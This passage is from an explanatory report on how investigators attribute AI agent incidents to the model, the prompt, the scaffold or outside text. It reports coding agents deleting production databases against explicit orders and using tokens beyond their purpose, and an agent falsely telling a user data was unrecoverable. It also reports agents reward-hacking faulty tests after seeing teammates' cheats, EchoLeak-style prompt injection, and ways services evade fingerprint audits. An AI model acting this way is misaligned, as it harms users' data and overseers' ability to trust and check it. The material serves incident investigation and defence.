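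In general, if $\pi$ is the probability of substitution before the test (the *prior*), $a$ the true-positive rate and $b$ the false-positive rate, the probability after a positive result is

$$\frac{a\pi}{a\pi+b(1-\pi)}.$$

The same formula applies to published results. In the API-TAIL experiment on Google's Gemma model with ordinary user settings, the method caught nearly every case of 10% substitution, but it also raised a false alarm in 6.9% of audits of the honest endpoint it flagged most often.

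| Prior | 95% true positives, 1% false positives | 100% true positives, 6.9% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 91% | 62% |
| 1% | 49% | 13% |

The prior has to come from other evidence, such as an invoice, a router's settings or a sudden change in cost, because there is no reliable base rate for substitution. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 endpoints in 2024, but that count is a weak basis for a prior of about a third because it included any deviation from Meta's weights and is more than two years old.

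The false-positive rate depends on which other models are plausible. LLMmap was wrong about 5% of the time overall. Its accuracy was lowest on Llama-3-70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with close relatives, including a version that another company had fine-tuned. If its overall errors had been spread evenly over the other 41 models, it would have mistaken any given model for any other only about 0.1% of the time. If the rival explanation is a close relative that triggers the first test in the table 10% of the time instead of 1%, a positive result raises a 10% prior to only 51%.

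A second positive result from an independent test would raise the 49% in the table to 99%. Repeating the same test helps much less when the error comes from a real resemblance between two models, because the resemblance will still be there.

### Near relatives and disguises

Telling model families apart is much easier than establishing the exact version. Classifiers that read only the output can distinguish unrelated models with about 98% accuracy and sizes within a family with about 80%, according to earlier results that Cai and colleagues cite. When they trained such classifiers to separate four models from their quantized copies, accuracy was between 49% and 52%, which is about chance. Model Equality Testing had power below 20% on the smaller models in their experiments. So investigators may be able to use a fingerprint to establish that a Llama model was running, but not whether it was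 the full-precision version the operator had tested.

Operator prompts can hide a model's identity without changing its weights. Pasquini and colleagues told six attacking models to give a false name, and the models complied in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. However, the style classifier already had samples from all six models, the scaffolds and the task. A prompt that also told the model to imitate another's style would be a harder test. In a smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues, instructions to hide the model's identity lowered LIDAR's accuracy in one scaffold from 97% to 92% and Model Equality Testing's by 33 percentage points.

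Training one model on another's outputs makes the two even harder to tell apart, and it explains many of the cases in which a model misidentifies itself. Wang and colleagues cite work on a method called GhostPrint showing that a provider can deliberately tune a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. They have not tested LIDAR against this kind of imitation or on agents that switch between models.

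A dishonest service can also recognize the test. Cai and colleagues explain that it could send standard audit questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Some fingerprinting queries are easy to spot because they contain strings no ordinary user would type, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that a service can filter them out with little harm to normal use. Pasquini and colleagues found that altering the replies to two kinds of query cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but a new set of queries restored most of it. An auditor's safest choice is to ask questions that resemble the operator's normal work, even if each reveals less.

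### Hardware attestation

All these methods infer a model's identity from its behaviour or its numbers. *Attestation* instead has the hardware certify what it is running. The usual basis is a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that keeps its memory isolated even from the machine's owner. A scheme for language models could work like this:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the approved weights and serving software. For a secret model, it can do this without publishing the weights.
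2. When a server loads the model, the protected hardware computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs that hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one.
5. For each call, the protected software signs the request, the reply and the hash together, so that a router cannot show a valid certificate while sending the work elsewhere.

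A signed reply would carry no statistical risk of a false positive, and a quantized copy of the model would have a different hash. The remaining risks are hardware flaws, stolen keys and software mistakes. A purely mathematical alternative, the *zero-knowledge proof*, can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but is extremely slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network.

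Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware promising because it requires much less computation than such proofs. But it needs particular chips and the provider's cooperation, and companies that substitute models have no reason to volunteer. It also has to be running before the incident, because nobody can attest afterwards to what an ordinary server had in memory.

### From identity to cause

Suppose an operator pays for one model, and a signed record shows that a cheaper one wrote `dropdb bookings` in the hotel case. The hosting company has breached its agreement with the operator, and the investigator knows to request its routing records. Whether the substitution caused the deletion depends on what the advertised model would have done with the same context. If the cheaper model names the live database in 6% of runs and the advertised model does so in 5%, the substitution made the deletion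 only slightly more likely. If the advertised model's rate is 0.1%, the substitution accounts for nearly all the risk. A fingerprint doesn't provide these rates, so the investigator has to measure them by running both models on the recorded context.

A match with the advertised model doesn't show that the model was at fault either. In run A, the scaffold's parser cut off the end of the database's name, so even a perfect identification would show only that the advertised model had written the correct command.

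## When do the operator's prompts, the tools or outside text explain the behaviour?

Investigators who know which model wrote a harmful command still have to find out why. A model with fixed weights can behave well one week and badly the next because of random sampling or a serving fault, but often the cause is different input text. That text comes from the operator, the scaffold, the tools, outsiders and sometimes other agents. Permissions may not affect what the model writes, but they limit how much damage it can do.

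| Possible cause | Sign in the trace | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator prompt | Unrelated conversations go wrong in the same way from the moment the prompt changed | Run the same user messages with the old and new prompts |
| Scaffold code that builds the context | The context contains text missing from the operator's saved prompt, or lacks text that belongs there | Compare the saved prompt with the context, then run the model without the difference |
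| Tool permissions | A valid call reaches further than the task required | Make the same call on a dummy system without a model |
| Tool description | The call fits the description, but the effect does not | Compare the description in the context with what the tool does |
| Injected text | After reading outside text, the agent starts something the user did not request | Run the model again without that text |
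| Message from another agent | The agent breaks a rule after reading another agent's message or work | Remove or relabel that message and run the model again |

### Grok's prompt and the code behind it

Two episodes involving Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, illustrate the first two rows. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The conversations shared little except the operator prompt, the scaffold and the model. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and said, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, that the new text had told Grok how to answer on one political subject. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the person who made the change had bypassed xAI's review process.

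xAI did not release the altered text, so outsiders had little evidence besides Grok's posts and xAI's own account. When Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll, xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible, according to The Decoder (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts from then on.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI (2025) traced the problem to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, which ran for 16 hours from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update added old instructions to the model's input. xAI's engineers looked for the harmful lines with *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. They identified three lines, which were instructions to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to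 reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to go along with hateful threads when it should have refused. After deleting the added instructions, the engineers simulated the problematic threads and confirmed that the problem was gone.

These were the right checks, but xAI published no counts of how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. It also wrote that no other services using its Grok models "were affected". If this means the other services behaved normally, it is good evidence against a fault in the model alone. But the sentence follows one about switching the bot off, so it may only mean the other services stayed online.

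An investigator inside xAI could have found the May change in the prompt's version history. In July, that history might have looked normal, and the extra lines would have appeared only in the model's context.

Outsiders had more evidence in July than in May, but it pointed to a different possible cause. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reported that on the evening of July 6, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The article cautioned that there might also be unpublished changes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to that line, Grok's training and the material it draws on. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, called the bot "too compliant to user prompts".

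The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the "politically correct" line xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts. This is consistent with xAI's account, because the upstream code could have taken the line from somewhere else. The history could also be incomplete, because xAI updated the published prompts by hand.

The timing was a better test for outsiders. The published line appeared about 31 hours before the faulty code went live, and Grok's posts were public and dated. Many antisemitic posts during those hours would mean that the old instructions were not the whole cause. The improvement afterwards is less informative because, according to The Decoder, xAI also rolled back the published prompt for a time, so it removed two possible causes at about the same time.

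### Permissions and the Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, which builds and hosts apps from plain-language requests, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. SaaStr reports that the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, despite repeated orders to change nothing, including eleven warnings in capital letters. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was using a single database for preview, testing and production at the time, and the app, though a demo, held real data.

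If the warnings were still in the context, the model made the first error. But a command from a development session could reach live data only because the databases were not separate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The changes he announced were all to the system around the model: separate databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the live code (Fortune, 2025).

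The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he then restored it. TechTarget reported Masad's explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". This error may therefore have a different cause from the deletion. The scaffold never supplied the facts about restoring data, although a better model would have admitted that it didn't know. Anyone with access to the agent's context could check whether it included the documents.

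The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is unusually well documented because the customer and the tool's host both published detailed accounts. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for trials, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It deleted the storage volume that held the production data, using a token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token only to manage web addresses.

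Another Railway customer described deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call eleven days before the PocketOS loss, in a post that mentions no AI agent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent. The tool could therefore turn one mistaken call into a serious loss, whether a person or an agent made it. The comparison does not explain why the PocketOS agent decided to delete anything.

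The documentation might also have misled an agent. One page had a warning that API deletions were permanent, while another described the dashboard's 48-hour recovery period. An agent that had read only the second page could reasonably have expected to undo the deletion. The PocketOS agent later said it had not read any of the documentation on volumes, and the context would show whether that was true.

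Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane writes that every token has full powers, while Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and says the narrower ones can restrict a token to one project or environment. They disagree partly because Railway's levels limit where a token works, while Crane also wants limits on which operations it permits. An investigator could test the levels by creating a token at each one and trying to delete a dummy volume. A token that worked only in staging could not have deleted the production data, even if it allowed deletions.

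Both agents wrote confessions, which many news stories quoted, but these are weak evidence of a cause. A model writes a confession after the event, in response to a question that usually implies guilt, and Replit's agent got an easily checked fact wrong in the same conversation. A confession can still help to show what was in the context. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", and Crane confirms that the quote matches the rules in use. But git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Whether the operator's rules clearly forbade the deletion depends on how broadly one reads that rule and on what the other rules were.

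Companies sometimes treat a permission fault as proof that AI was not involved. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their costs had an outage. According to the Financial Times report summarized by The Standard, the outage lasted 13 hours and began when Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

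Narrower permissions probably would have prevented the outage, so the broad permissions were one of its causes. But it does not follow that the cause was "not AI", as Amazon claimed. That claim would be more convincing if Amazon had shown that an engineer with the same task and permissions would also have deleted the environment.

### Injected text and EchoLeak

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four conditions for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Copilot: the attacker's email, Copilot's access to the organization's content, a model that followed instructions in text it had retrieved, and a route by which data could leave. Removing any one of them would have stopped this attack. The email came from the environment, the access from permissions, and the instruction-following from the model, while the exit route depended on the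 software around the model. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and reported no known use against customers, so it was a hazard in the OECD's terms.

Models ignore many instructions planted in their context, so finding one does not establish that it caused the behaviour. The evidence is stronger if the model's action uses an address or file name found only in the planted text, and the model behaves normally in runs without that text.

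Ezell and colleagues could not take the analysis that far with public information. Microsoft had not published the design of Copilot's filters, and little was known about which emails would get past them. They also could not determine the cognitive error, which affects the choice of repair. If the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's, labelling outside text more clearly might be enough. If it recognized that the commands were not the user's and complied anyway, fixing it would probably require more training or a block on the outgoing request. Without the records, outsiders could not judge how much risk remained after Microsoft's patch.

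The victim may have no trace of an injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI has since fixed. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the leak could be missing from the logs of the user's browser and company devices.

### Messages from other agents

Text from another agent can change behaviour without containing any instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed agents not to treat the test's inputs specially, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the test's expected answer.

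When agents running OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents with the same weights in teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier submissions. Of the agents whose file contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

Those two figures probably exaggerate the effect of the cheat. The submissions came from live teammates working on the same problem, and a problem that led one agent to cheat may well have led the others to cheat anyway. Vaid also ran an experiment that used prepared files to control the number of cheats. There, one accepted cheat raised the same model's rate from 44% to 96%, which is still a large effect.

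The operator's prompt explains the first cheats, including the 44% cheating rate among agents with no cheat in view. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated while the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions rather than to teamwork. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With it, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

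This kind of influence is easy to miss in a trace. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. The agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their chain of thought, but Vaid puts more weight on experiments that changed only the label, because written reasoning can leave out the real cause. Adding one line to the file, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

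The effect can also carry over to a later task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a second problem, with an empty file, in the same conversation. They cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had also been empty. The gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%) when a new agent took on the second problem with only the first agent's notes. An investigator who had only the log of the second task would therefore lack the message that best explained the cheating.

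Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, and cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### If a better model would have refused, is the prompt still the cause?

The first reason to blame the prompt is that it changed while the model did not. According to xAI, Grok's antisemitic replies began with the old instructions and stopped when engineers removed them. Models are supposed to follow operators' instructions, and one that questioned every request for a blunt tone would be useless for much ordinary work. Operators also control their prompts and can correct them in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes far longer and may introduce new faults.

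The case for blaming the model is that operators often do not ask for the harm. None of the three lines xAI identified mentions Hitler or Jews. Many operators want a chatty, blunt bot, and a provider can foresee that some will word that request badly. xAI wrote that Grok should have responded "responsibly" or refused. Prompts also have limited control over a model's behaviour. Crane writes of safety rules that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing." According to The Decoder, a New York Times analysis found that changes to Grok's prompts shifted many of its answers, but that it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

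Blame depends largely on how much of the harm the prompt specified. In May, someone told Grok to give a particular political answer, and it did. The prompt deserves most of the blame, even if a better model would have refused. In July, the instructions asked for a manner of speaking, and the rest of the harm came from how the model responded to hateful threads. xAI described the July cause as "independent of the underlying language model", which is accurate about where the change was made but does not fully explain the posts.

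Comparing models on the same context can make the argument more precise, but the investigator still has to choose a baseline. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time with no accepted cheat in view and 96% of the time with one accepted cheat by a teammate in view. The rates for another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, although its figures come from a slightly different experiment. An investigator could use the Shapley value to divide luna's 96% between the model and the teammate's cheat. If Claude is the standard for a sound model, the cheat accounts for 26 points and the model for 70. If terra is the standard, there are 79 points to explain, of which the cheat accounts for 46.5 and the model for 32.5. A provider whose model is no worse than its competitors can fairly argue for using terra as the standard, but customers who were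 promised a model that follows rules can fairly argue for using Claude.

Fixing a behaviour by changing the prompt does not prove that the prompt caused it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a new xAI model, searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The searches were visible, and several people reproduced them, but The Decoder reported that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk's views. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to stop the behaviour.

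## Can software find the failing step in a trace?

An investigator can test a suspicious message by deleting it and running the model again, but must first find that message, and a long run can contain more than a hundred steps. Three experts needed about 84 hours to find the decisive mistakes in one set of 184 failed runs. Researchers would like language models to read the trace of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong. They call this task *automated failure attribution*. "Agent" has a narrower meaning here, because most of the systems they study are teams of agents that take turns on one task, each with its own prompt and tools.

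### Three definitions of the failing step

Suppose the hotel-booking firm uses such a team, and a developer asks it to delete the test database, `bookings-test`.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Gives the coder the wrong port number for the database server |
| 2 | Coder | Gets a connection error and finds the right port |
| 3 | Coder | Writes a script containing `dropdb bookings` |
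| 4 | Reviewer | Approves the script, although its job is to check scripts against the developer's request |
| 5 | Executor | Runs the script, as it runs every approved script, and deletes the live database |

The earliest mistake is step 1, by the planner. It did no damage, because the coder corrected it at once.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look instead for the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run as it would have gone with a correct action at step $t$. The failing step is

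$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

Correcting step 1 would leave the bad script in place. Correcting either step 3 or step 4 would save the database, so by the definition the failing step is step 3, the earlier of the two, and the responsible agent is the coder.

This depends on what happens after the corrected step. In the paper, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If those adjustments included repairing later, unrelated mistakes, correcting step 1 would also make the run succeed, and the earliest mistake would usually fit the definition. A later mistake would fit only if the later agents respond to the correction but still make their own independent mistakes.

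Chen and colleagues use the third definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, where the failing step is the earliest point after which failure is inevitable. Here that is step 4, taken by the reviewer, whose job was to catch the error.

So the agent at fault is different under each of the three reasonable definitions, and a program trained on labels from one definition would score lower on labels from another. Rerunning the team with a corrected step would not settle which agent is at fault, because correcting either step 3 or step 4 saves the database. As *SIRCA* (2026) points out, methods that look only at the final outcome often cannot separate the origin of an error from the steps that passed it on.

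The disagreement also occurs in real traces. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, define the critical failure as the earliest one from which the system does not recover. They re-examined a trace from Zhang and colleagues' dataset in which one mistake was marked as decisive. They found that the team of agents had recovered from that mistake by handing the work from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The team failed permanently only later, after an error involving an invented file or path.

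The agent that acted at the failing step may not be the one responsible for the failure, so *LongRCA Bench* (2026) scores the step and the responsible agent separately. If the planner had told the coder to run `dropdb bookings` and the coder had obeyed, the benchmark's rules would place the error at the planner's instruction.

### How accurate are the models?

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, whose runs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-crafted team whose runs have 5 to 130 steps. The tasks are questions that require research, and a run fails if its answer is wrong.

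GPT-4o read the traces in three ways: all at once, step by step until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the trace that contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, at 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, at 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged over the same conditions, would get about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the step result was barely better than chance. On the longest traces, all three methods scored close to zero.

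Models have improved a great deal since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published new results on Who&When in October 2026:

| | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 33–34% | 7–9% | 26–35% | 15–26% |
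| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The ranges for GPT-4o cover tests with and without the correct answer to the question supplied. The newer models' figures come from fewer traces. Every hand-crafted result is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 traces. If so, Opus 4.8 found the failing step in only one more trace than Opus 5. With so few traces, a score of 35.7% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 54%.

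Identifying the agent that failed is easier than identifying the step, partly because an agent acts many times in one run, so a guess that picks the wrong step can still pick the right agent. In the hand-crafted team, the web-browsing agent is also most often at fault, so always blaming it would be more accurate than choosing an agent at random.

Inaccurate verdicts can still be useful when combined across many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often in the hand-crafted team, even though they were usually wrong about the step in any one run. An operator with several hundred failed runs could rank agents this way to decide what to repair first, but someone investigating a single incident can't average out the errors.

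A verdict is more useful to that person if it comes with evidence. Barke and colleagues have a program derive explicit rules from the tool descriptions, the operator's policies and the trace so far. One rule might be that the number of T-shirts an agent reports must match the number in the tool's reply. The program checks the rules at every step, and a language model then uses the list of violations to pick the critical step. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 75% over earlier methods in finding that step. A person can also check each violation against the trace without trusting the model's judgment.

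### Reading a model's activations

Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether a model that names the wrong step lacks the information to name the right one. They gave traces to seven small open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that gives each step the score

$$s = w^\top \hat{x} + b,$$

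where $\hat{x}$ is the step's activations, rescaled, and training sets $w$ and $b$ from traces with known failing steps. The step with the highest score is the prediction. The model itself does not change.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of three prompting methods found the failing step in 14.3% of the generated traces and 7.1% of the hand-crafted ones, while the probe found it in 47.6% and 28.6%. The probe's accuracy on the generated traces was close to that of GPT-5.6 Terra's own answers.

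The comparison favours the probe, though, because it learned from labelled examples in the same dataset and the prompted models did not. Some of the probe's success could come from patterns in the labels, such as failing steps tending to come early in a run or belong to a certain agent. A classifier trained only on each step's position and speaker would show how much, but the paper compares the probes only with prompting.

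A second experiment, called *grafting*, provides stronger evidence. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. The researchers used labelled traces to find a few heads that tended to focus on the failing step. On new traces, they took a vote among those heads and fed the result into other heads that strongly influence the answer. Qwen 7B then named the right step in 30.2% of the generated traces, about twice its best score with prompting, but in only 10.7% of the hand-crafted ones. The model therefore seems to contain some information about which step failed, at least in short traces. Both techniques require access to the weights, so only the provider could use them on a closed model.

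### Full and partial traces

Who&When leaves out what each agent had read. To measure what this costs, Chen and colleagues removed different parts of the 220 complete traces described in the section on logs and had the same software look for the failure:

| What the trace contains | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the descriptions of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
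| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% gain in finding the step, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. The agent is easier to guess from a partial trace than the step is, because an agent's role is often clear from what it writes. To find the step, the software has to work out what information each agent had when it acted.

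These tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably score higher, but they still could not recover a warning that was never logged.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the software found 52% of the failing steps that fell in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. A bad plan can look reasonable until something goes wrong much later. This weakness is serious for incident work, where the origin matters most. Letting the software rerun the system from a suspected step raised its overall accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

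### Assigning a failure to part of the scaffold

Other software tries to identify the part of the scaffold that needs repair. HarnessFix, which Chen and colleagues present in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, divides the scaffold into seven areas: the execution environment, tool interface, context and memory, control flow, logging, verification, and permissions. It works from both the trace and the scaffold's code:

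1. It turns the trace into a list of steps, recording what each step received, what it returned and what it changed.
2. It links steps through which information passed, and notes which rule in the scaffold moved the run from one step to the next.
3. It ties each step and link to the lines of code, prompt template or tool description behind it.
4. Starting from the failure, it follows the links backwards, makes a list of suspects and examines the evidence for each. It then names the responsible steps and the areas of the scaffold they involve.

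In one run, an agent had to request a payment. The documentation it had retrieved required the email address of the person receiving the payment, but the agent's request left it out. The scaffold suppressed the resulting error and recorded the call as a success. A completion check accepted the recorded success as progress and let the agent declare the task finished, although no payment request existed. HarnessFix assigned the failure to control flow, verification and logging.

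These are real faults, and repairing any of them might have given the agent a chance to try again. But the model had also omitted a required field, and "the model" is not one of HarnessFix's seven possible answers. This design is sensible for a tool meant to repair scaffolds, but it means HarnessFix cannot be used to determine whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

The researchers tested the diagnoses against human labels on 80 failed runs, 20 from each of four benchmarks. HarnessFix found the responsible step in 85% of them, compared with 55% when it had only the raw trace. Its score for naming the area of the scaffold rose from 58 to 86 out of 100. The 85% isn't directly comparable with the much lower results on Who&When, because HarnessFix had the scaffold's code. The researchers also drew all 80 runs from scaffold failures, which had already settled the hardest question, whether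 the model or the scaffold was at fault.

With GPT-5 mini, the repairs raised the share of tasks completed by between 6.3 and 18.4 percentage points. Moving one repaired scaffold to four other models without further changes improved each model's result by 5.5 to 9.5 points. The gains on other models are fairly good evidence that the repairs fixed something in the scaffold, since those models were not used in the diagnosis. They are weaker evidence about the cause of any particular failure, because a good scaffold can also compensate for a model's mistakes.

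In *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 reads the scaffold's code and a batch of failed runs and writes a report attributing the failures to planning, action (which includes tools) or memory. The system then generates revised scaffolds, keeps the best and trains small additions to the agent's model to suit them. The researchers measured task scores on five datasets, using two small Qwen models, but did not compare the fault reports with human judgments. Scores can rise even if a report is wrong, because the system tried eight revisions and kept the ones that worked.

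In one experiment, they paired scaffolds and models from different rounds of improvement and tested each pair on 114 tasks. The original pair succeeded in 69.3% and the final pair in 77.2%. The final scaffold averaged only 71.9% with earlier models, and the final model averaged 71.1% with earlier scaffolds. Much of the gain therefore came from the match between the two, although the first and last pairs differ by only nine tasks. In *When Agents Fail*, a much larger comparison of scaffolds, Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of scaffolds changes with the model. A report that has to blame either the model or the scaffold will misdescribe failures caused by a mismatch between them.

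*Co-Harness* (2026) lets its diagnosing model blame the agent. Five of the six root causes listed in the instructions are faults such as an ambiguous prompt or a bad tool description, and the sixth is "agent_error". The diagnosing model must choose exactly one, so in the payment case it could not report both the missing field and the swallowed error.

### From failed tasks to incidents

Most of this software starts from a task that failed, but a harmful run may complete its task. If an agent fixes a bug and publishes a password along the way, a benchmark that checks only the bug fix counts the run as a success, so the run never enters a collection of failures. The harm can also come at a step that fits none of the three definitions. *StepSafe* (2026) marks three moments in an unsafe run: the first action that reveals preparation, the first that is itself unsafe, and the first that does irreversible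 harm. In the invented trace, the irreversible harm comes at step 5, where the executor works as designed.

A partial exception is the dataset of Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, which includes 532 unsafe actions among its 1,351 traces. The software knows which action was unsafe and has to find the earlier item that led to it, such as a user's instruction, a stored memory or a tool's output. One simple method adds the items $c_1, c_2, \dots$ to the context one at a time and measures how much each raises the probability of the action $y$:

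$$s_i = \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

The method ranked the labelled cause first for 34% of unsafe actions and 62% of actions that served the user's task. The researchers intended it as a baseline, and better methods may do well. The task is close to what an investigator needs, but the unsafe actions come from security tests, and each trace is labelled with exactly one primary cause, with any others listed as links in a chain.

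Naming the agent at fault also narrows down the cause less when agents share a model, as they often do. In Who&When's generated systems, every agent ran on GPT-4o. If a coder and a reviewer use the same model, they differ in their prompts, tools and context. The coder's mistake could come from any of those or from the shared model.

Identifying the failing step doesn't by itself show whether the model or the scaffold caused the failure. In the hotel case described earlier, runs A and B both ended with the shell running `dropdb bookings`. In run A the scaffold's parser had shortened a correct command, and in run B the model had written the wrong one. If a trace stores the model's output and the executed action as a single step, software could identify that step correctly in both runs and still miss this difference. Some failures originate outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*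 (2026) advises ruling out the test's grader and the execution environment before blaming the agent. It also warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make the verdict reliable.

Blaming the wrong layer leads to the wrong repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which false entries planted in agents' shared memory caused behaviour that looked like misalignment in the model. Retraining the model would have left those entries in place.

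## How do replays and component swaps test which layer mattered?

Reading a trace can suggest that a message, tool or prompt caused a failure, but many things in a trace accompany the failure without causing it. To test a suspected cause, an investigator has to change it and run the agent again. A *replay* does this from a recorded point in the trace. A *component swap* replaces a whole layer, such as the model or the scaffold, and keeps the others fixed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs support from such a test, or at least from a method validated against such tests.

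### The replay procedure

Suppose that in the hotel case the scaffold had replaced the early conversation with a summary that left out the developer's warning, and the model then wrote `dropdb bookings`. To find out whether the missing warning mattered, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the model wrote the command. Restore what the agent had at that moment: the context, the model version, the sampling settings and a copy of the environment.
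2. Run the unedited version many times.
3. Edit one element. Here, put the warning back into the summary.
4. Run the edited version the same number of times.
5. Grade every continuation by the same rule, such as whether it names the live database. A grader who doesn't know which version produced a continuation is less likely to favour one.
6. Compare the two rates.

With invented numbers, the results might be:

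| Context | Replays | Replays that name the live database |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Warning restored | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Neutral sentence of the same length added | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The third row is a placebo, included because any change to a context can shift the output a little. It shows that the drop came from the content of the warning. Restoring the warning lowers the rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. If the rates were exact, at least three-quarters of the deletions under the recorded context would not have happened with the warning, so the summary was probably a but-for cause of this one. Even with a clear warning, the model still names the live database in 10% of replays.

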